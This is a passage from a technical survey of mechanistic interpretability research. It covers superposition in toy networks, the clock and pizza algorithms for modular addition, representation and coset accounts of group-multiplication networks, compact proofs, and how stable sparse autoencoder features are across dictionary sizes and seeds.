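About 9/16 of the neurons are in P, 3/16 each in Q and R, and 1/16 in S. Other combinations of the four groups give any other function of the two bits, including XOR. For a different pair of inputs, the same neurons fall into different groups.

Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over each group. The positive and negative weights also nearly cancel, because 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.25 is only 0.0125. In the sparse construction, all the weights are zero or positive, so other active inputs can only raise the readings.

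Newgas estimates that the variance of each answer is proportional to s²/n for the dense solution and to s/(√n · (log m)²) for the sparse one, where n is the number of neurons and s is the number of active inputs. Doubling the number of neurons therefore halves the variance of the dense solution but divides that of the sparse one by only about 1.4. Doubling the number of active inputs quadruples the dense variance but only doubles the sparse one, so the dense solution should be better when few inputs are active.

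Newgas acknowledges that this estimate is rough, and it doesn't fully explain the result. Without the unknown constants, it favours the dense solution only when s is below √n/(log m)². For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this threshold is about 1.5 using natural logarithms, but the networks had three active inputs. The sparse construction is also hardly sparse at this size, because under its formula each neuron reads about two thirds of the inputs.

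Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas used in training, is another likely reason. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, one weight of 1 adds 1 to it, while a hundred weights of 0.01 add 0.01 in total. This could also explain why the dense solution appeared even in networks with enough neurons to give each pair its own.

The solution stopped working when too many inputs were on. With about ten or more on, some networks just added 0.4 for each member of the pair that was on, especially networks with no more neurons than inputs. In others, the first layer stayed at its random starting values.

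Random first-layer weights also work well. When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights, the trained readout followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor in comparison. Hänni and colleagues had already proved that a suitable weighted sum of the outputs of a wide enough random layer can approximate any of the ANDs, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The ReLUs are still necessary, because no weighted sum of the inputs equals their AND. Since a readout can recover ANDs from a random layer, a researcher who trains one and finds x₁ AND x₂ has not shown that the network uses it, or even that training put it there. The same problem appeared when alignment maps were fitted to untrained networks, and here it arises with a linear readout.

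### A dispute over a similar model

Braun and colleagues used the name "compressed computation" earlier in 2025 for a different toy model, and later papers dispute whether that model computes in superposition. The model has 50 neurons and has to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed more than 50 functions.

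Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace this advantage to an unintended effect of the design. Braun and colleagues had placed the inputs along random directions that overlapped slightly. The overlap made the training target equivalent to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it. As they increased the mixing from zero, the advantage grew at first and then shrank. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single training runs without error bars, but the different tests all support the same explanation.

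In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one function and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The total squared errors are almost the same, 1 and 0.98. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.48, so training strongly favours spreading the error across both functions.

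Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network computed half the functions and ignored the rest when trained to minimize squared errors. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the errors, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved one function's activations onto the neurons of another function that used the same number, the second function's output was always the largest. The outputs were only about 81% of the correct values, which limits interference with inactive outputs.

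They also rebuilt the network from a list of the neurons for each function and just three numbers. The numbers were a weight for neurons on the list, a weight for those not on it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher than the original's, while a network that ignored half the functions had 28 times the original's loss. The lists are also part of the description, but they take only a little over 2,000 bits, far less than the network's 10,000 weights take.

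Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so this is largely researchers correcting their own work. Unlike Braun's model, the later network is a good example of computation in superposition. Its inputs are continuous, so the phenomenon isn't limited to logic. For the same task and architecture, the penalty on errors determined whether a neuron-by-neuron description would work.

### Reading logic from the signs of weights

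Adler and Shavit's construction for inputs that appear in few ANDs gives each AND its own set of neurons, and both of the AND's inputs feed into that set. Sets for different ANDs can overlap, as long as no two overlap too much. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit call this *feature channel coding* in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) and look for it in trained networks.

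One of these networks has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It learned to compute the OR of eight two-input ANDs, with each input appearing in exactly one AND. The two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights on the neurons that had a positive weight on the output. For example, x₃ and x₁₁, which form one AND, had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while x₉ and x₁₃, which form another, had them on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. The network used neuron 4 for four of the eight ANDs.

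Because of the overlaps, a wrong pair such as x₃ and x₄ also activates some of these neurons. Neurons with a negative weight on the output help cancel the effect. They tend to have opposite weights for the two inputs of an AND, so they respond when only one is on.

The pattern is clear enough to recover the formula without running the network. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the one whose weights were most strongly correlated with its own. In networks trained on enough data to learn the formula well, this almost always found every pair. But the method assumes that the formula consists of ANDs of two inputs, and the search is easy because the researchers already know to describe the network in those terms.

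The codes also didn't let these networks compute more ANDs than they had neurons. In a larger experiment, each AND had four inputs, and errors began to accumulate when the number of ANDs reached about the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting weights. A network with 32 inputs and 32 neurons has 1,024 first-layer weights. About half belong to neurons with a positive effect on the output, and about half of those are positive, which leaves 256. A neuron needs four positive weights to code for an AND, so 256 weights are enough for 64 codes, or two for each of 32 ANDs.

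The trained networks came close to this limit. But random weight signs would already give each AND about one such neuron, since 16 neurons have a positive effect on the output and each has a 1/16 chance of having four positive weights. The codes are therefore convincing for short formulas, but much harder to tell from chance near the limit. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks didn't really achieve superposition, but they show that training can spread logic over shared neurons even when there are enough neurons to keep the functions on separate ones.

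These codes look very different from Newgas's dense solution, but the two tasks also differ. Adler and Shavit give each AND its own set of neurons only when its inputs appear in at most q^(1/4) of the q ANDs. They give each input that appears in more ANDs a random set of neurons, which they reuse for all of that input's ANDs. In the all-pairs task with 100 inputs, q^(1/4) is about 8 and each input appears in 99 ANDs, so their theory predicts a code for each input. In the formula with eight ANDs, the threshold is about 1.7 and each input appears in one AND, so it predicts a code for each AND. Training produced roughly these codes, although Newgas's were much denser than those in the theory.

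### What remains of the Boolean circuit

Boolean circuits are useful largely because one gate's output can be another's input. Gates can also be chained this way in superposition, but only if the intermediate answers are accurate enough. Hänni and colleagues prove that in some cases a weighted sum can separate "true" from "false" for each of two features, but no following layer can make their AND separable in the same way. The gap between true and false may be too small for the next layer to use. Even with a larger gap, errors can grow at every step.

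They add a layer after each step to reduce the interference. According to their proof sketch, a network can then imitate a circuit with m gates per layer on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that turn on at most s gates per layer. The network needs about m^(2/3) · s² neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, and twice as many layers as the circuit. Depth therefore still matters much as it does for Boolean circuits. A single layer of neurons can replace several layers of gates, but in their construction its width grows exponentially with the number of layers it replaces.

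There is little evidence that trained networks correct errors, because most of those described here have a single hidden layer. Hänni and colleagues cite a finding that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, barely affect its output, which they consider weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer evidence from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that large language models correct errors in specific features.

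Gates in these networks do not each have one location. In Newgas's network, the circuit for a single AND includes every neuron. We could read the same AND from a random tenth of them, but Newgas estimates that the variance would be ten times as high. The circuit has no natural boundary, so the smallest sufficient set of neurons would mostly depend on how much error the researcher accepts. The codes found by Adler and colleagues have clearer boundaries, but they still overlap.

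The outputs of these networks are also approximate. Rounding makes them correct only when few inputs are on, whereas a Boolean circuit for AND is correct on every input. A description in terms of gates should therefore state which inputs it holds for. Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear whether even a large share of the features in real networks are sparse.

The number of parts is a poor measure of size. Adler and Shavit's bounds suggest that the number of bits in the weights is a better guide than the number of neurons to how many different functions a network can compute. But the number of bits needed depends on how much the weights have to specify, not on how many outputs there are. "The AND of every pair" describes 4,950 functions of 100 inputs in a few words, but an arbitrary list of 1,000 ANDs can take thousands of bits to write down in any language.

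## Networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

Most of the networks discussed so far learned logic functions, for which gates are the obvious parts to look for. Addition *modulo p* is an algebraic operation that keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. XOR is addition modulo 2, and hours on a clock are added modulo 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Mathematicians have several exact descriptions of this operation, so researchers can work out what each one predicts about a network and then check. But the algebra defines only what the network computes, and researchers have disagreed for several years about how the network computes it.

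### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right but failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call *grokking*.

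Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. It does this at several *frequencies*. At frequency k, going from one number to the next turns the position by an angle w = 2πk/p. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the position of the sum:
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
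sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Compare this position with that of each possible answer c:
cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score for c adds up the last line over the frequencies in use, with a positive weight αₖ for each:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1, the largest possible value. If p is prime, any other answer makes every cosine less than 1.

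For example, let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. This puts 3 at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 gives (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
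| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answer with one frequency and 1.60 higher with two. Modulo 113, the gap with a single frequency would be only about 0.0015, which small errors could easily reverse. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

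### The same weights as neurons and as waves

A *Fourier transform* rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Suppose a neuron has these weights on the inputs 0 to 6:

1.00, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22.

The list is the cosine of frequency 2, so its Fourier transform has a single nonzero entry. The list looks irregular, but the wave becomes visible if we put the inputs in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, which goes up by 4 each time, modulo 7. The weights then fall and rise smoothly: 1.00, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62.

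In the network for addition modulo 113, the weights from the 512 hidden neurons to the 113 scores form a table of 57,856 numbers. Nanda and colleagues reproduced this table with an error of under 0.55% from the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, which takes ten numbers per neuron, or 5,120 in total. Most neurons need even fewer because each mainly uses one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation, and these neurons affected the scores almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency.

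So neurons are a reasonable choice of parts here, but the algorithm is hard to see from individual neurons. A researcher who examined 44 neurons of frequency 14 one at a time would find 44 similar periodic patterns, and might not notice that weighted sums of these patterns give cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

The two descriptions can't contradict each other, because they describe the same weights, but describing the network in terms of waves leads to different experiments. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's loss (its average error) rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. This is good evidence that the network's correct answers come from those frequencies.

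The choice of waves also matters. Earlier researchers found that the weights of networks that had learned to multiply modulo p contained all the frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the choice of transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 3 by 5, we can write them as 3¹ and 3⁵ and add the exponents. This gives 3⁶, which is 1, the same remainder we get when we divide 15 by 7. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same as adding their exponents modulo 6. Mathematicians call these exponents *discrete logarithms*.

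If we describe the network's input weights using waves over the exponents instead of the numbers, we need only a few frequencies, and the neurons fall into clear groups by frequency. As with parity, most of the apparent complexity came from the description language. But the researcher has to know which transform to try, and for most tasks nobody knows this in advance.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm above the *clock*. The clock's second step multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. ReLU layers cannot do this directly, but attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes, can scale one quantity by another. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared one with ordinary attention to one whose attention always weighted both inputs equally.

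The network with constant attention seemed to use another algorithm, the *pizza*, which starts from the midpoint of the two positions:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the sum. When the factor in front is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre. In the example with p = 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at 205.7° and the midpoint of 0 and 1 is opposite it, at 25.7°. Doubling either angle gives 51.4°, the position of 1, which is the answer to both sums.

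A ReLU layer can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The score for c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The table shows the correct answer's score at frequency 1 for every pair that sums to 1 modulo 7.

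| a and b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm is unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so they can compensate. At frequency 2, for example, the pizza score for 2 and 6 is 0.90.

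Zhong and colleagues used these differences to test which algorithm each network had learned. In the pizza algorithm, a and b matter only through their midpoint, so a small change to either position has the same effect on a score. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one position depends on the other position. The measured similarity between the two effects was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

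They also measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its variation among all pairs. This fraction is 0 if the difference completely determines the score. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the networks with only some of the circles on which the networks place the numbers. With one circle, the constant-attention network was right on 33% of pairs, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles, it was right on 91% of pairs, and the ordinary network on 100%. For single circles isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

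These tests show a real difference between the two networks, but not between two fixed types. As Zhong and colleagues mixed more ordinary attention into constant attention, networks moved from the pizza algorithm towards the clock algorithm, and some may have used both. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and at most 12% of deeper ones placed the numbers on clear circles, so neither algorithm describes most of the networks they trained.

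### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer perceptrons all use a version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, if n is a product of factors that share no divisor greater than 1, a number's remainders after division by each factor determine its value modulo n. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

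A wave can pick out a *coset*, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus. Modulo 6, for example, the cosine of frequency 2 is positive only at 0 and 3, the multiples of 3. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets because its only factors are 1 and itself, but a wave can still pick out a similar set. Modulo 7, the cosine of frequency 2 is positive only at 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours when counting in steps of 4. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, and only the right answer is at the peak for every frequency.

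McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score, their formula gives four frequencies for a modulus of 113 and twelve for a modulus of a million. The number of frequencies also grew logarithmically in trained networks of all three kinds, and the researchers could usually replace the first-layer neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy.

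These findings are about the networks, but whether they make the clock and the pizza one algorithm is mostly a question of wording. Any wave is positive over an unbroken part of its cycle, so a neuron that follows a single wave will pick out an approximate coset regardless of what the rest of the network does. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits may be very different. Zhong and colleagues could accept all of this and still say that the circuits differ.

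Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, also dispute the circuits. In a clock, attention adds the angles, so the inputs to the hidden neurons should form a circle, with one point for each sum. In a pizza, they should form a disc, because the midpoints lie at different distances from the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined these inputs at one frequency in each of two networks published by Zhong's group, a clock and a pizza, and found a disc in both.

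They explain this by the *phases* of the waves, which set where the peaks are. If a neuron's waves for a and b have the same phase φ, its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb)cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)sin φ.

It therefore depends only on the midpoint of a and b. If the two phases are unrelated, four coordinates matter instead of two, and the points form a *torus*, the surface of a ring. The points formed a torus in multilayer perceptrons that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together. Across hundreds of trained transformers, the phases for a and b usually matched, and the kind of attention made only a small difference.

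The hidden layer still has to double the angle of the midpoint, which we can call θ. Suppose there is a neuron for every phase φ, with activation ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) and output weight cos 2φ. Adding them up over a full turn gives

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ),

and cos(2θ) is cos(w(a + b)). The distance of the midpoint from the centre multiplies the result, which gives the pizza formula. A real layer has only finitely many neurons, but 16 evenly spaced phases already come within about 4% of the integral. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) treats the ReLU layer in this way, as numerical integration, and uses the integral to bound the layer's error without running every input.

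The disc is good evidence that attention did not finish the addition in the published clock network. This part of the dispute is about the network itself. But the evidence may not apply to every clock, because Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads in their network approximately multiplied sines and cosines. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in gradients and scores also remain. Whether these differences amount to two algorithms depends on how much detail we include in an algorithm.

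Another apparent conflict arises because two groups measured neurons at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations after the ReLU with products of sines and cosines, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to the ReLU in the first layer with sums of single waves. Both descriptions can be right, because the ReLU of a sum of waves contains products of waves.

The shape of the waves is partly a modelling choice. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) considers idealised ReLU networks that use cosines throughout, square waves throughout, or square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs. All three add correctly if they are wide enough, so perfect accuracy can't show which idealisation is closest to a trained network.

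### Representations and cosets of permutations

A *group* is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group, called S₅, where combining two permutations means performing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual task as completing the group's multiplication table. The network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and has to predict the product for the other 8,640.

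*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the explanation based on rotations to other groups. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). According to the paper, the network converts x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer z by the *trace* of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when z = xy, because the matrix is then the identity. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation by an angle t is 2 cos t, so the scores are the same as before, apart from the factor of 2.

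A representation is *irreducible* if it can't be split into smaller ones. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study an idealised form of training for two-layer networks and prove that, from random starting weights, it drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. This supports describing these networks in terms of representations, whether or not people find that description readable.

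Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a different account of the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A *subgroup* is a subset of a group that is itself a group, and multiplying all its elements by one fixed element of the original group gives a *coset*. For example, the 24 permutations in S₅ that move object 1 to place 3 form a coset. In a typical neuron, the contributions of x and y cancel when their product is in a particular coset. When the neuron is active, it therefore raises the scores of the answers outside that coset. Together, many neurons with different cosets can single out the right answer.

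The two accounts can coincide, as they do in S₃, the group of six permutations of three objects. Three of the permutations are even, meaning they take an even number of swaps, and three are odd. Let s(x) be +1 if x is even and −1 if it is odd. This *sign* is a representation by 1 × 1 matrices, because s(xy) = s(x)s(y). It also labels two cosets, because the even permutations form a subgroup and the odd ones are its other coset.

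Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe how a network can use the sign with only two neurons:

score(z) = s(z) − s(z) · ReLU(s(x) − s(y)) − s(z) · ReLU(s(y) − s(x)).

If x and y have the same sign, both neurons are 0 and the score is s(z), which favours even answers. If the signs differ, one neuron is 2 and the score is −s(z), which favours odd answers. We can describe this as multiplying two signs or as checking whether x and y are in the same coset. No experiment could decide between these descriptions, because they refer to the same steps.

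For larger representations, a neuron can fit the representation account without fitting the coset account. For example, each permutation in S₃ rearranges the corners of an equilateral triangle, so it can be represented by a 2 × 2 matrix. The trace of this matrix is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing, −1 for the two rotations and 0 for the three swaps. A neuron with these traces as its weights would fit the representation account but not the coset account, because the weights are not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element.

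Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on the two permutations that leave object 1 in place, and 0 on the other four. This neuron fits the coset account, but it mixes the triangle representation with a constant. Subtracting ⅓ from every weight removes the constant, and the resulting weights of ⅔ and −⅓ fit both accounts.

Wu and colleagues found that the individual neurons in all their trained networks fitted both accounts. They also proved that, for a neuron to fit both, the matrices of the representation must permute a finite set of points, such as the corners of the triangle, and the neuron's weights must give the position, along a fixed direction, to which one of these points moves. In S₅, the simplest example is a set of five points in four dimensions, all the same distance apart. Chughtai's and Stander's groups were therefore both right about single neurons and had described different properties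 of the same weights.

Neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. The representation account didn't show how ReLUs multiply matrices. The coset account specified when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not how large their sum should be otherwise, and it left out the output biases. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, so a set of five points needs at least 25 neurons. These neurons' outputs add up to a score that depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, and for some representations this score is provably highest at z = xy.

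This account also solves a puzzle from Chughtai's group, which is why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The common representation needs only 25 neurons because its smallest suitable set has five points, while the rare one needs 100 because its smallest set has ten. This difference is a property of the network that the representation account alone gives no reason to expect.

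### Testing the accounts with compact proofs

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by intervening on their networks. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account couldn't hold and got broadly similar results. They therefore turned to a stricter test, the *compact proof*, which uses a description of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy in fewer steps than checking every input would take.

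*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests the method on small transformers that find the largest of K numbers, using one layer of attention and no other hidden layers. To see how a description could shorten a proof, suppose K = 4 and each number is between 0 and 63. Checking every input takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. If we know the network picks out the largest number through attention and then copies it to the output, we can check the attention on the 2,016 pairs of different numbers and the copying on 64 numbers. We then have to assume the worst about how the errors combine, so the proof may guarantee a lower accuracy than the network really has.

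The proof also has to assume the worst case for anything that the description leaves out or gets wrong. A good description should therefore give a short proof, a high guarantee or both. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes proofs shorter. They judged how faithful a description was by how tight the guarantee was. They made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about copying. The main obstacle was small errors in the weights, which had no pattern to exploit and whose worst-case effects accumulated from step to step.

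Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their proof first uses the description to build an idealised network, whose scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The right answer therefore outscores the next best by the same margin on every input, and running the idealised network on one input is enough to find that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It counts the real network's answer to an input as correct if the margin is larger than this bound.

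| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Account by Wu and colleagues, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Same account, the 55 networks without known deviations | 91.7% | – |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half. Many of the failures occurred because the network lacked neurons for some pairs of points or because its neurons didn't all measure the points along the same direction. The average of 91.7% excludes these networks, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how well the account describes the networks that training produces.

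Wu and colleagues couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from either of the earlier accounts alone, but this doesn't show that the earlier observations are false. A guarantee of 0% only means that the proof failed, and they acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the coset account into a proof. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because a proof can't guarantee a higher accuracy than the network has.

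The networks without a guarantee also fitted both the representation and coset accounts, even though their neurons often combined in ways that Wu and colleagues could not explain. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Even if this is true, we would still have to find out how each network combines those cosets.

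## Features and weight components extracted from language models

For modular addition, researchers could write down the algebra first and then look for it in the network. Nobody has a list of the parts to look for in a language model, so researchers usually learn one from the model itself. Most use sparse autoencoders, which split the model's activations into features. A newer approach splits the weights into components. Both methods start from random numbers and have settings that the researcher must choose, so researchers can change either and check whether they get the same parts.

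### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

For an activation vector x, a basic sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

and training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, averaged over the training data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

Researchers call the entries of f *latents* and their number m the *dictionary size*. Each latent has a direction, a column of W₂ that usually has length 1. With no limit on length, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions. A popular variant called *TopK* drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Neither objective depends on what the language model later does with x.

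Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each has its own direction of length 1, all at right angles, and the network represents a blue square by adding "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with six latents can use the same six directions. A blue square then activates two latents with a value of 1 each, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. An autoencoder with nine latents can instead give each combination its own direction of length 1. A blue square then activates one latent with a value of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so when the autoencoder has enough latents, training favours the nine combinations over the six properties that the network represents. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1, which allows only one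 active latent, has the same effect, because a single colour or shape can't reconstruct a blue square.

### Larger dictionaries add some features and merge others

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. To test for completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call *stitching*. If adding a latent reduces the smaller autoencoder's error, the latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already had this information and its reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new latent should replace its old counterparts.

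Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They treated a latent in the larger dictionary as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7, an angle of more than about 46°. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were missing from the dictionary half its size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, and the larger one's was 0.29 higher.

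Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To split them, Leask and colleagues used a *meta-autoencoder*, an autoencoder trained on the directions of another autoencoder's latents. It rewrote each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four of 2,304 new ones. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

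The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. The result doesn't show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" out of these parts, because its later layers might use the Einstein direction as a single unit that happens to point roughly the same way as the directions for related concepts. But it undermines the idea that making a dictionary large enough will yield indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task, and other researchers have proposed choosing it by description length.

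### The same settings with a different random seed

Even at a fixed size, the list of features depends on the random *seed*, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of the two runs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights (W₁) and once using the decoder weights (W₂). They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

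Two runs of a 131,000-latent dictionary trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%, and even after nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents had appeared in no other. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared.

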